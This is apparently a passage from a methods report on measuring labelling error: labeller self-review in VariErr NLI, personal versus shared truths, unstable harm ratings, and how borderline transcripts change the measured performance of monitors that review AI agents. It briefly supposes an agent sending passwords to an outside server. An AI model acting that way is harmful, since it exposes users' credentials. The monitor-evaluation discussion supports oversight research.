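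### Separating slips from differences of view

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked labellers to judge their own and each other's reasons for choosing a label. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose several labels for a pair and had to write a reason for each label, which produced 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, all four judged whether each reason made sense, without being told who had written it.

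One pair of statements was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and that inserts can cost as much as $5. One labeller called this a contradiction but later rejected the reason she had given, although two of her colleagues accepted it.

Labellers upheld 88.6% of their own reasons. When the researchers dropped the labels that labellers had rejected on reviewing their own work, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Slips explain part of the disagreement, but an average of 1.5 different labels per item remained. Ordinary items would probably show less variation, because these came from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement. The labellers also saw one another's reasons before judging their own, so some may have rejected a reason because a colleague's argument changed their mind.

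Chew and colleagues used these data to test their model of labelling error. An extended version gives each labeller a personal truth for each item, made up of a shared interpretation and a lasting individual difference. They compared two definitions of error. Converted into probabilities, their estimates are roughly:

| | Error means departing from the consensus | Error means later rejecting one's own label |
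|---|---|---|
| Typical chance of error | 18% | 7% |
| Easy item to hard item | 9% to 32% | 7% to 8% |
| Careful labeller to error-prone labeller | 14% to 23% | 2% to 21% |

(The ranges run from one standard deviation below the typical case to one above.) Departures from the consensus depend mostly on the item, while self-rejection depends almost entirely on the labeller. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus but odds of self-rejection about a third lower, so labellers tended to stand by their readings of them. However, the researchers used the labels to identify which items were ambiguous, and this accounts for some of the link between ambiguity and disagreement.

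Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe this task better than a single shared truth, but their evidence is mixed. They also modelled who accepted whose labels. By their test, personal truths should make acceptance vary much more between labellers, and between particular pairs of people, than between items. The estimated variances were 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairs of people, but 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was in how readily each judge accepted labels, but judges can differ in strictness even when every item has one right answer. The data come from four people doing one task. Chew and colleagues caution that the results don't prove that several answers are valid, since two people with the same bad habit would also agree consistently.

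### Borderline cases for monitors

A written policy determines the correct answer in many of the cases a monitor reviews. If the policy forbids sending passwords to an outside server, an agent that does so has clearly broken it. But the policy may not specify whether an agent is allowed to open a password file while repairing a login page.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts who labelled 25 records of AI agents agreed with one another 92.6% of the time. But when flags are rare, high overall agreement is weak evidence that labellers agree on the cases that matter. In one of *PairPref*'s checks, one person accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of items but disagreed on the only one that either of them rejected.

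Judgments of harm can also be unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues examined people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. Leaving out the least consistent raters raised the average harm rating and reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, though. Someone who rates everything near 100 will be very consistent, so selecting for consistency may just select strict raters.

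Borderline cases can determine which monitor looks better. In the original example, monitors A and B each read 10,000 transcripts, of which 500 were harmful. Suppose that only 200 of the 500 clearly break the policy and the other 300 are borderline:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violations flagged, out of 200 | 160 | 170 |
| Borderline transcripts flagged, out of 300 | 140 | 30 |
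| True-positive rate if borderline transcripts deserve a flag | 60% | 40% |
| True-positive rate if they don't | 80% | 85% |

A catches more than B if borderline transcripts deserve a flag, and less if they don't. The flag rates of 10% and 6% don't show which is the case. They imply an average error of at least 2% if every transcript has a right answer, but that minimum falls to 0.5% if 3% of transcripts have none. The developer can appoint a panel to rule on borderline transcripts, or report results for clear and borderline cases separately.

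### Which estimates keep their meaning

Suppose the target is agreement with a stated standard, meaning written rules and a named group that applies them where they are unclear. Most of the methods then still work, but few do if each labeller has her own right answers:

| Method | If the target is a stated standard | If each labeller has her own right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits from flag rates | Still hold, using the curve for cases the standard leaves open | Don't apply, because a gap may be pure taste |
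| Misses that surface later | Work if the events that surface are the ones the standard covers | Don't apply |
| Random assignment with reviewed flags | Works if reviewers apply the standard | Shows whose taste is closer to the reviewers' |
| Overlapping labels | Work if labellers share the standard's meaning and err independently | Count minority tastes as errors |
| Random audit | Works if the checkers apply the standard | Measures distance from the checkers' taste |
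| Repeat labels by one person | Give a minimum error rate | Estimate slips, but not repeated mistakes |

Random assignment no longer helps in the last column because S differs between labellers. There, S is the share of pairs in which the labeller prefers the longer response. If one labeller truly prefers it in 70% of pairs and another in 50%, their flag rates will differ by 20 points even if neither makes a mistake.

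Overlapping labels can give a more accurate error rate when correctness is defined by the written instructions than when it is defined by expert judgment. In the bad-rule example, the agreement formula's estimate of 9.4% is almost exactly right when labels are checked against the instructions, but far too low when they are checked against expert answers. The estimate would also be too low against the instructions if all the labellers misread them in the same way.

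The same approach can be badly misleading when labels reflect personal taste. Suppose three labellers always prefer the more concise response and two always prefer the more detailed one. If Dawid and Skene's algorithm starts from the majority vote, it will count the two as wrong on every pair where the more concise response is the less detailed one, even though all five labellers reported their preferences accurately.

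Pairs with no right answer inflate measured error rates even when the standard is clear about everything else. If 10% of pairs have no right answer but the checkers must pick a winner, a labeller who chooses at random on those pairs will disagree with the checkers on half of them. This adds five percentage points to her measured error rate. The developer can avoid this by letting the checkers mark such pairs as undecided and leaving them out of the count.
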